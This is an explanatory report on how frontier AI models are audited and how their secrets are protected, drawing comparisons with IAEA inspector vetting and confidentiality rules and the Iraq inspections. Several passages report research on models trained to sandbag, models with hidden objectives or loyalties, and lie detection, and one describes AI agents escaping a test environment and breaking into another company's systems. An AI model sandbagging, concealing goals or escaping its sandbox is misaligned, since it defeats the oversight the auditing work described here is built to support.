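# Who may audit a frontier AI model, and how its secrets are protected

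## What an auditor needs to see and what a developer fears losing

An AI audit is a check of a developer's systems, practices and claims by an outside party with access to non-public information. The audits with the most at stake concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which only a few companies build. Governments, customers and insurers who want to know how dangerous such a model is can try the public product and read what the developer has published, but beyond that they mostly have to take the developer's word.

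Auditors could check a developer's claims against evidence, but the evidence they need is often what a rival or a thief would want. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, then publishes a reassuring summary. An auditor could use the full test record to check whether the summary is fair, but the record might also help somebody grow the virus. Disputes over who audits a model, which files they may open and what they may publish tend to arise from this conflict.

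### The material at stake

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one that performs no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A model therefore loses frontier status once newer models are far enough ahead, even if it hasn't changed.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An auditor with full use of them can retrain the model to see what it is capable of, and can search its internal workings for patterns that correspond to honesty or lying. A thief who copies them has the whole product, and can run it without the filters and account checks that the developer puts around the public version. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have already had research secrets stolen, though not necessarily weights.

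Training data, the material a model learned from, helps an auditor infer which dangerous abilities the model may have picked up, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. An auditor might ask, for example, how much text with both peaceful and harmful uses got past the developer's filters. One risk of a leak is that a competitor could copy how the developer chooses and cleans data. Some datasets also hold personal information that privacy law protects.

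Internal evaluations are the developer's own tests of its models' abilities and behavior, along with the records of those tests. An auditor can use the records to tell whether a low score came from a model that lacked the ability or from a test too weak to find it, and whether the developer reported only the results it got with safeguards switched on. Developers can share such material without revealing much of it. For example, OpenAI once gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. Full transcripts would be much stronger evidence, but they might expose details about particular pathogens or ways around the safeguards.

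### Secrets of the company, secrets of the state, and hazards

Developers keep these things secret for different reasons, and the reason determines who can properly agree to release them. A company's own secrets are commercial: the model's design, data recipe and training methods. The company can share them on whatever terms it likes, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. These secrets could be stolen, but Charnock and colleagues point out that an auditor who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

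A company has no right to disclose state secrets. Export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information, and a government may object to an auditor's visit as well as to the disclosure. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site evaluation the most secure format but judge it unfeasible for now. States may see it as an intrusion on their sovereignty and fear espionage, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors can monitor AI work closely without coming near those installations.

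Some information is unsafe to publish no matter who consents, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards or a transcript with usable advice on a pathogen. Protecting it therefore means controlling who receives it and how they store it. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security, and redacting sensitive details that are not essential to the result.

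The weights of a model that excels at breaking into computers are at once a trade secret, a national security concern and a hazard. Charnock and colleagues also list reputational damage among the risks of wider access, since an auditor's discovery of bad behaviour could become public. That would harm the developer, but it is a weak reason for secrecy because audits are meant to find bad behaviour.

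### Levels of access

The usual terms for an auditor's level of access come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model, and adds "outside-the-box" access to everything around it.

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs through an interface and reads the outputs. If the developer offers this before release, with the safety filters off, the auditor can test the claim that the model itself cannot reliably help with a new kind of cyberattack, which ordinary customers cannot test through the filtered product. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit should have at least this much access, because outputs are concrete evidence about the specific system. They also warn that overly broad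 access can damage a company's competitive position or let bad actors exploit weaknesses. Black-box testing is limited because nobody can try every input. Investigators who arrive after an incident also normally start with black-box access, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that going deeper requires the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal states, such as its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and the probability it assigned to each possible next word. An auditor can then test whether the answer the developer passes on is the model's answer to the question asked. In an experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, an automated auditor that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing on this test.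 Grey-box access also carries a risk for the developer, because an outsider can use word probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its design.

White-box access lets an auditor examine a model's weights and retrain it. The auditor can then test the claim that the model has no hidden ability that a little more training would bring out. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to underperform on purpose. They found that prompting could not reliably recover the lost performance, but training on a single correct example always did. Training was less useful for identifying which models were underperforming on purpose, because some of the normal models improved too.

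None of this requires giving the auditor a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. This depends on secure computing. Papers also define the access labels differently. Casper and colleagues place retraining under white-box access, Charnock and colleagues allow some of it under grey-box, and Brundage and colleagues list custom retraining as outside-the-box. An agreement that promises "grey-box access" therefore leaves much unclear unless it lists what the auditor may do.

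Outside-the-box access covers documents, staff and company systems. With it an auditor can test whether employees followed the developer's own release procedure, which no amount of access to the model would reveal. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the material by what it can prove:

- Organisation charts, policies and board minutes show what the company intends. They carry little security risk.
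- Written procedures and system documentation show how it designed its controls. A leak would help an attacker to plan around them.
- Interviews, walkthroughs and incident records show whether the controls work in practice, and can expose weaknesses that no document admits.
- Logs, evaluation results and the weights give direct evidence of how systems behave. They are the most sensitive of all.

Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX to warn against auditing only the paperwork. The procedures existed, but audits of actual operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them. Documents can still be useful to an auditor. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. It gave METR non-public material to check the argument. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated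 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how far to trust its result, as well as what access the auditor had. By frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues mean that a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information checks what a developer claims about safety and security, and also judges how well its systems and practices meet the relevant standards. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

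| Level | Duration | Typical access | Rough cost | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface to several versions of a model, some internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal states, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
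| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, authority to examine any process | Several million dollars a year | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware supply |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independently selected teams | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in cryptography |

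The important change comes at AAL-3, where auditors start trying to rule out deception by the company. At lower levels, they can catch mistakes and sloppiness but assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The standard for AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this level.

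In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the highest level of existing practice and recommended it as the minimum for all frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It described AAL-3 as possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Its cost figures are estimates given "with very high uncertainty". Several of its more than forty authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have both experience of audits and an interest in demand for them.

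### How much access a given question requires

The assurance levels are based on the assumption that more confidence requires deeper access. Goyal and colleagues tested how far that holds. Their automated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network trained to answer one audit question from the information they supply about the target model. They varied the probe's access (from the output alone inward through the model's layers), data (the number of queries) and computing power (the size of the probe), and ran each combination 64 times. A curve joining the combinations that perform equally well shows how many more queries, if any, would make up for a layer that the developer refuses to open.

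They began with fairness. For a model *f* that makes yes-or-no predictions about people in two groups, labelled A = 0 and A = 1, the fairness gap is

|E[*f*(x) | A = 1] − E[*f*(x) | A = 0]|,

the distance between its average predictions for the two groups. Across 1,650 small models, deeper access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, as long as the probe was large enough to make use of them. This is what one would expect, because the gap is a property of the outputs and the outputs were already visible.

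A developer can also swap answers, responding to a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how well the probe detected this by AUROC, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest from dishonest cases. With only the model's yes-or-no output, the score stayed at about 0.50 however many queries the probe had. The numerical score behind the output added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

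The third task was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie, using four openly available models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer closest to the output, which raised the score by 0.13. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More training data could not fully replace that layer. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts with no hidden layer scored 0.90, while one trained on 100 transcripts with one layer scored 0.92. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and for one kind of lie deeper access made the results worse.

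The lie-detection result suggests a compromise in which the developer gives the auditor one layer's activations, which is much less to hand over than the weights. The evidence for this is still narrow. The first two tasks used tiny models with five input numbers, the lies used for training were ones the model had been prompted to tell, and the study did not test access to weights, training data or documents.

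Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether deeper access helps auditors. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, which Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only an interface did not. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and set an AI agent to find them. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs through ordinary chat, and in up to 58.0% when a second model supplied it with many varied prompts. No tool that read internal states did as well, partly because the agent often failed to use or understand what its tools turned up. A better investigator might get more out of the same access, so the choice of auditor matters as much as the depth of access.

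### Four powers over an audit

Control of an audit consists of four powers: choosing the auditor, refusing a particular auditor, limiting what the auditor sees, and limiting what the auditor publishes. A developer can hold any of them without the others, though arguments about control often treat them as one.

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms to prevent this. They cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Those fees gave Andersen a strong reason to please its client. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor.

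Refusing a named auditor is a narrower power than choosing one. Someone else draws up the list, and the audited party may strike names from it, as states can with IAEA inspectors. It may have legitimate reasons to do so, such as a candidate's ties to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. But if it can refuse without limit, it can keep striking names until nobody with the right expertise remains.

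A developer that accepts every auditor can still decide how much they see. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. Auditors can also be limited by how much time they get. Outside evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model of 2025, while under the European Union's code of practice for such models, at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

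A developer can give an auditor extensive access and still control what is published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information could appear in the public one. This right of approval is narrower than a veto, which would let a company stop the whole report. A right to demand redactions can be narrower still if it covers only specified kinds of information. Readers of a redacted report cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret, a hazard or an embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors read the full text and state publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

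## The IAEA's rules on choosing inspectors and keeping secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt for decades with a version of the problem that AI auditors now face. It sends inspectors into places that governments consider sensitive to check that states do not divert nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium, from peaceful uses to weapons. The IAEA calls this system of checks safeguards. A government can reject a particular inspector.

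Most of the work is bookkeeping. Inspectors read a plant's records, measure and sample the material, and attach seals and surveillance equipment. For each area of the plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = (last physical inventory + increases − decreases) − current physical inventory.

A small difference may be measurement error. A larger one needs an explanation, because somebody may have removed the material.

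A state must consent to IAEA safeguards, usually by signing a safeguards agreement, even if it already belongs to the agency (Rockwood, 2013, *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*). Most states consented because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised in it not to acquire them, and agreed to let the IAEA verify the promise. Some states also accepted inspections as a condition of receiving nuclear supplies. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

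The IAEA's rules on inspectors and secrets come from three texts. The Statute, its founding treaty, took effect in 1957. INFCIRC/153, from 1972, is the template for the agreements that NPT members without nuclear weapons sign. The Additional Protocol of 1997 is an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Member states negotiated it after inspectors uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq in 1991. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* reprints INFCIRC/153 and the Additional Protocol.

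### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

An IAEA official cannot inspect a state until the IAEA has designated that official for that particular state. Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, the agency designates inspectors "after consultation with the State". INFCIRC/153 goes further, since under paragraph 9 the IAEA must secure the state's consent. Paragraphs 9 and 85 together lay down this procedure:

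1. The Director General, who heads the IAEA's staff, writes to the state with the official's name, qualifications, nationality, grade and any other relevant particulars.
2. The state has 30 days from receiving the letter to reply.
3. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the official, and informs the state.
4. If the state objects, the IAEA must propose one or more alternatives.
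5. If the state refuses repeatedly, and this would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, a body of member states that oversees the agency.

A state that has accepted an inspector can still object "at any other time after a designation has been made", and the IAEA must then offer somebody else. This is usually called de-designation. A state could therefore watch how an inspector works for several years and then withdraw its consent.

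The state does not have to give a reason in either case, although the Director General must supply details about the candidate. The state might suspect the inspector of spying, dislike the inspector's nationality, or want to remove someone who asks good questions, and the IAEA would have no formal way to find out which.

Under INFCIRC/153, a state can also keep an inspector out without refusing, by not replying within the 30-day limit, because the Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted. As a partial remedy for new agreements, the IAEA appoints temporary inspectors for the first checks if it cannot complete the designations within 30 days of the agreement taking effect.

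Under Article 11 of the Additional Protocol, a state can no longer block an inspector by failing to respond. Once the Director General notifies the state that the Board has approved an official as a safeguards inspector, the state has three months to reject that person. If it does nothing, the inspector counts as designated. A notice sent by registered mail counts as received after seven days, so the state cannot claim that it never arrived. The state can still refuse an inspector without giving a reason.

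A designated inspector may also need a visa, which gives a reluctant state another chance to delay. Under INFCIRC/153, the state must grant visas "as quickly as possible". The Additional Protocol instead sets a one-month limit and requires visas to allow multiple entries and last at least a year.

The IAEA normally gives the state between 24 hours' and a week's notice of a routine inspection and names the designated inspectors who will come, but it may carry out some inspections unannounced. The state's officials may accompany the inspectors as long as the officials do not delay or obstruct the work.

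### What the Board of Governors can do

Paragraph 9 of INFCIRC/153 allows the Board to consider repeated refusals "with a view to appropriate action" but does not define that phrase. The Board's more specific powers are in other parts of the agreement and in the Statute.

Under paragraph 18, the IAEA's Board can call on the state to act at once if it decides that a step is "essential and urgent" for verification, even while the state is disputing the matter through other channels. Paragraph 19 covers the more serious case in which the IAEA can no longer verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. The Board may then report the state to all IAEA members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly, cut off nuclear assistance, and ask for the return of material and equipment. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. For persistent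 violations, the General Conference of all members can suspend a state's membership rights by a two-thirds vote on the Board's recommendation.

The Board used both paragraphs against North Korea in 1993, in a dispute over access to sites. In February it declared access to two more sites essential and urgent. North Korea did not provide it, and about five weeks later the Board found that the IAEA could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and reported the country to the Security Council.

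The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of members voting, so the state under discussion cannot block action alone. But the Board cannot use any of these powers to designate an inspector over the state's objection. It can only make the consequences of refusal more serious, and how serious depends on what other governments are willing to do.

A state that thinks the IAEA has misread the agreement can ask the Board to consider the question, and the Board must invite the state to take part in the discussion. Either side can also take most disputes to a panel of three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. The exceptions are disputes over the Board's findings under paragraph 19 and the measures that follow from them.

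### An example: three refusals in a row

Suppose the IAEA proposes an inspector to a state on 1 March 2027, and the state refuses on the last permitted day. A week later the IAEA proposes a second inspector, then a third, and the state does the same each time. The table assumes letters sent under the standard agreement arrive on the same day, and notices under the Additional Protocol count as received after seven days.

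| Step | Standard agreement only | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA sends the first name | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Last day to refuse | 31 March | 8 June |
| IAEA sends the second name | 7 April | 15 June |
| Last day to refuse | 7 May | 22 September |
| IAEA sends the third name | 14 May | 29 September |
| Last day to refuse | 13 June | 6 January 2028 |

The Protocol helps when a state fails to answer, because the first inspector would be in place after 8 June. But it slows the process if a state is determined to refuse, since three refusals take just over ten months instead of three and a half. The IAEA can avoid most of this delay by sending several names at once, which both texts allow.

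Whether a third refusal justifies a referral to the Board depends on who else can do the work. If the state has already accepted twenty other inspectors with similar skills, inspections continue and the Director General has little reason to refer the matter. If the three were the only available specialists in, say, uranium enrichment, the refusals impede inspections and a referral is justified. A state could therefore refuse many inspectors without consequence if it accepted enough others who could do the work.

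Suppose the Director General refers the case, and on 5 July the Board calls on the state to accept a suitable specialist. The state says it is only using its rights under paragraph 9, and on 12 July it asks for arbitration. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two have another 30 days to choose a third, so the panel may not be complete until 10 September. The panel then has no deadline for its decision, and all three inspectors are still outside the country. The Board does not have to wait for the panel. It can report the state to the Security Council if the IAEA can no longer verify the state's material without a specialist.

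### Limiting what inspectors learn

A state that has accepted an inspector can still protect its secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Under paragraph 8 of INFCIRC/153, a state can also have inspectors read especially sensitive design documents on its premises instead of giving the IAEA a copy. Inspectors can return to read them again.

In the United States, companies can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for this treatment. The NRC considers the company's competitive position, the country's promise to cooperate with the IAEA, and the IAEA's duty to protect commercial secrets. A trustworthy promise of confidentiality can therefore make it easier for a regulator to release information.

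A state can also ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors then measure the material going in and coming out to work out whether any is missing, without studying what happens inside. This resembles black-box access to an AI model, except that inspectors can rely on conservation of mass to check their totals, and an AI auditor has no comparable check.

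The rules treat military secrets separately. The NPT bans nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine propulsion. Under paragraph 14, a state can withdraw material from safeguards for these uses. It must keep the IAEA informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but the IAEA does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

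Managed access, under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, covers the wider range of places that inspectors may visit under that agreement. At the state's request, the two sides agree limits on a visit, which might mean covering equipment or following a set route. There are three permitted grounds:

- to keep information that could help others make nuclear weapons from spreading;
- to meet requirements for safety or physical protection, meaning security against theft and sabotage;
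- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information.

The limits must still allow the IAEA to obtain "credible assurance" that the place holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Several states wanted broader grounds. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, describe the debate using the records of the committee that drafted the Protocol in 1996 and 1997. Australia suggested national security, Germany classified information, and Mexico confidential or restricted information. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything as classified. The committee left out all these terms and listed narrower categories, including one that covered Germany's main concern, the design of centrifuges for enriching uranium.

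Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state has the final say on which items are commercially sensitive, while the IAEA has the final say on which activities are necessary for its check. Greece wanted to write the IAEA's part of this into Article 7, but the chairman thought this unnecessary because everyone already understood it that way. In a centrifuge plant, for example, the state could insist on covering the machines, and the IAEA could insist on wiping a surface near them to test for traces of uranium. They would have to find a way to take the sample without revealing the machines' design.

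Inspectors and the state may have to agree on managed access quickly. Inspectors already on a site can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. During field trials, they got such access within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. However, Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the records on how the two sides should agree on managed access in so short a time. States can reduce the problem by naming the sensitive places in advance, but the Protocol does not require them to.

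These narrow grounds bind states that have given up nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT choose how much inspection to accept. During the negotiations, the United States argued for keeping the grounds for managed access few and specific. Yet it accepted the measures for itself subject to a "National Security Exclusion", according to *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an article-by-article analysis of the American protocol. This matters for AI because most leading developers are in the United States and China, which are both nuclear powers under the NPT and have never lived under the rules that the IAEA applies to most of its members.

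### What the IAEA may publish

Inspectors inevitably learn some secrets. Article VII.F of the IAEA's Statute forbids the Director General and staff from disclosing industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. It also bars them from taking instructions from any government, and member states promise not to try to influence them.

Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA as a whole to "take every precaution" to protect confidential information. The agency may not pass on anything it learns under the agreement, with two exceptions. It can give specific information to the Board and to staff who need it for safeguards work, but only as far as their duties require. It can also publish summaries of the nuclear material under safeguards if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

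Inspected states can therefore veto publication of those summaries, which gives them more control than they had under the older system, INFCIRC/66 (also reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies). Under that system, the Board could publish summarised lists of inspected items on its own authority and needed the states' agreement only to publish further details.

A state cannot use its veto under paragraph 5 to stop the Director General from telling the Board about a suspected violation. The state receives the results of inspections and the IAEA's conclusions. Other readers get much less. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the IAEA's annual safeguards reports give overall results without a breakdown by state. The report for 2007, for instance, covered 82 states with both a standard agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had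 remained in peaceful use in 47 of them, and was still evaluating the other 35.

The Board is made up of governments, so confidential information reaches national officials who do not work for the IAEA and are not bound by Article VII.F. A state may therefore worry about who reads the report even if it trusts every inspector.

### What happens if an inspector talks

States wanted stronger protection for their information because they would hand over much more of it under the Additional Protocol. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" for confidential information, with rules for handling it, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for actual or alleged breaches. The Board must approve these arrangements and review them periodically. It generally endorsed a first version in March 1997 and asked for additions later that year.

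The duty of secrecy continues after an inspector leaves the IAEA. The agency's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021) reproduces a letter of complaint in which Iran's ambassador quoted the staff rules. Under Staff Regulation 1.06, employees may not pass on unpublished information, use it for private gain, or publish anything based on it without the Director General's approval. These obligations "shall not cease upon separation from the Secretariat". According to the letter, departing staff must also declare that they have kept no confidential safeguards documents and promise not to reveal what they know.

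The IAEA has few ways to enforce that promise. It can discipline or dismiss current employees, but with former employees it is limited to steps such as investigating, sending a warning, and making sure they no longer have access to its systems. It has no police or criminal court, and the Statute, INFCIRC/153 and the Additional Protocol set no penalty for leaking.

National courts could punish a leak, but only where national law makes it an offence. Germany proposed that every member state should treat a breach by an IAEA employee as a violation of its own secrecy laws. Brazil wanted the IAEA and the injured state to use "all available means" against the person responsible, and South Korea suggested an independent commission to enforce the rules. None of these proposals reached the final text. The committee accepted the IAEA staff's argument that detailed measures would need regular updating,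 and left it to the staff and the Board to decide what to do about a breach.

Germany's proposal would have given prosecutors a law to use, but a former inspector might live in a country whose government did not want to prosecute, perhaps because it was glad to have the information. Brazil cited the difficulty of prosecuting former inspectors as a reason to give the IAEA less information.

The injured state could bring a claim against the IAEA itself. During the negotiations, the agency's staff pointed to paragraph 17 of INFCIRC/153, under which the parties settle claims for damage from safeguards according to international law. Compensation might cover a company's lost sales, but it could not restore the secrecy of a centrifuge design.

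Accounts differ on how often this happens. Rosenthal and colleagues, writing for a US government laboratory in 2010, knew of no case in which the IAEA had broken its duty under paragraph 5. Iran's ambassador alleged two decades of leaks, and asked for a way to complain about former staff and a confidentiality commission like the one for chemical weapons inspections.

### Should a state be able to refuse an inspector?

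Supporters of the veto can argue that safeguards exist only where a state has agreed to them, and that some states might not have signed if they had to admit anyone the IAEA chose. The agency's Statute also requires it to respect its members' sovereign rights. A system with a veto and nearly universal membership may detect more than a stricter system that the most worrying states refuse to join.

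Fear of spying is a more specific reason. IAEA staff may not take instructions from governments, but each is a citizen of some country, and a state cannot be sure that an inspector is not secretly working for a government. Managed access is a poor defence against this. It can hide a machine, but a spy might be more interested in the layout of the site, the guards' routines or the names of the scientists. During the Protocol negotiations, Australia made the related argument that states in tense regions had good reason to limit what inspectors learned about physical protection.

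The weak penalties for leaking strengthen the case for letting states veto inspectors. A state that cannot count on punishing an inspector who leaks secrets has more reason to be careful about whom it admits.

The main objection is that a state with something to hide can use the same power. Since it gives no reasons, it can remove an inspector for being good at the job and let others assume a security concern. It can also shape the whole team by nationality, as Iraq did before 1991. Inspectors who see a colleague lose access to the country after pressing hard may become more cautious. Iran has withdrawn its acceptance of experienced inspectors.

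Referral to the Board only partly solves this problem. It applies only when repeated refusals would impede inspections, and losing the best specialist may weaken an inspection without the Director General being able to prove that it was impeded. The state can also time its refusals to cause delay, then accept somebody just before the Board meets.

Refusing an inspector does more harm when that inspector is hard to replace. The IAEA can often send another trained inspector to count the same material by the same method. AI auditors with the right expertise are harder to replace, so if an AI developer could also refuse them without giving reasons, two or three refusals could do as much damage as many more would in nuclear inspection. An AI agreement that copied the IAEA's procedure would therefore need stricter terms, such as requiring the developer to explain its refusals in confidence to somebody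 outside the company, or setting a fixed limit on their number.

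## Iraq, 1976 to 1999: inspections with and without a veto over inspectors

Until 1991, Iraq could refuse any inspector the IAEA proposed, and it admitted almost nobody from outside the Soviet bloc. After Iraq lost the Gulf War that year, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers and took away Iraq's say over who they were. The new inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme that the earlier ones had missed, and helped to dismantle it. But the United States also used the new inspectors' work to gather intelligence and choose bombing targets.

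### Short visits to four places

Much of what is known about the early inspections comes from Roger Richter, an American who worked for the IAEA until June 1981. He testified in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981) that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq since 1976. Iraq had recently accepted a French inspector, who had not yet visited. Iraq's preference for Soviet and East European inspectors continued, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, written after the Gulf War, reports that Iraq usually refused visas to inspectors without a passport from one of those countries.

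Other states also chose which inspectors to admit. Richter said that most countries would not let Soviet inspectors in, so the IAEA had very few of them. Most of those Soviet inspectors worked in his section, which covered Iraq, Israel, India and Pakistan, and he called himself its "token American". American inspectors mostly went to places such as Japan, South Korea and Western Europe.

Inspectors came to Iraq two or three times a year. According to the Los Angeles Times, a single inspector announced the visit long in advance, stayed in Baghdad for two days at most, and was accompanied by an Iraqi official even at meals. Inspectors worked at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre outside the city with hundreds of buildings. Former inspectors interviewed for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a training series from the American government laboratory PNNL, recalled that they could enter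 four places there: two small reactors, a fuel store and a pilot plant for making fuel. After an air raid in 1981, Iraq surrounded the site with a bank of earth at least 30 metres high.

At a reactor, inspectors checked the operator's records against a list of the material that Iraq and its suppliers had declared. They then counted the fuel, measured any fresh fuel to make sure it was not a dummy, and looked for the blue glow that radioactive fuel gives off under water. They had no authority to search for undeclared material. They could not enter Iraq's "hot cells", shielded rooms where technicians could extract plutonium from used uranium, unless Iraq declared that the rooms held nuclear material. Iraq also owned about 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate that would come under safeguards only once Iraq purified it.

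### Richter's disclosures

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a large research reactor that France was building at Tuwaitha. Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Five days later, Richter telephoned US Senator Alan Cranston from Vienna. Richter resigned on 16 June, giving up a new five-year contract, and testified on 19 June.

Richter told the senators that Iraq could have put undeclared uranium in the reactor after one inspection, taken it out before the next, and extracted the plutonium in the hot cells. He estimated that the reactor could make 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for several bombs. He also disclosed how many inspections Iraq and the IAEA had agreed on, where the inspectors came from, and which facilities Iraq had left out of the design information it gave the agency. He had learned these details through his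 job, and the IAEA normally kept them confidential.

The committee's chairman, Charles Percy, read Richter the secrecy clause of the IAEA Statute. The clause does not specify whether the duty continues after an inspector resigns. Percy let Richter decide what he could say.

Richter had made an earlier disclosure that was harder to reconcile with the Statute. In 1980, while still an inspector, he sent the US mission to the IAEA a report with his views on Iraq and some information. *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three*, from the news agency JTA, quotes his warning that Iraq was working towards a nuclear weapons capability within five years. The State Department later admitted to JTA that it had received the report. Richter may have felt that he had nowhere better to turn, but he privately gave his own government an assessment of a country under inspection.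 A state that refuses inspectors because of their nationality may be trying to prevent such disclosures.

At the hearing, a State Department official objected that the 1980 report was secret. Cranston praised Richter for an act of conscience. Senator John Glenn replied that officials could not release secrets whenever their conscience told them to. Percy asked Richter to paraphrase the passage he had wanted to read, although reporters already had it and the committee later printed it in full. Cranston had also given reporters internal IAEA documents, which he said came from American sources at the agency.

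### The agency's reply, and what later evidence confirmed

Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated* reports that the IAEA's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, insisted that inspectors or French technicians would very probably have detected any cheating. Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards, made the technical case in *Safeguards and Tamuz*. He wrote that he could go beyond the agency's usual secrecy rules because so much was already public.

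Gruemm argued that two or three inspections a year were enough at the time, because Iraq had only about 12 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and the IAEA assumed a bomb would take 25. The agency intended to inspect every two weeks once France sent more fuel, and to install cameras later. He calculated that the reactor could make at most one or two bombs' worth of plutonium a year, and doing so would have required visible changes to the reactor and several full loads of French fuel. He also pointed out that Richter had never been to Iraq.

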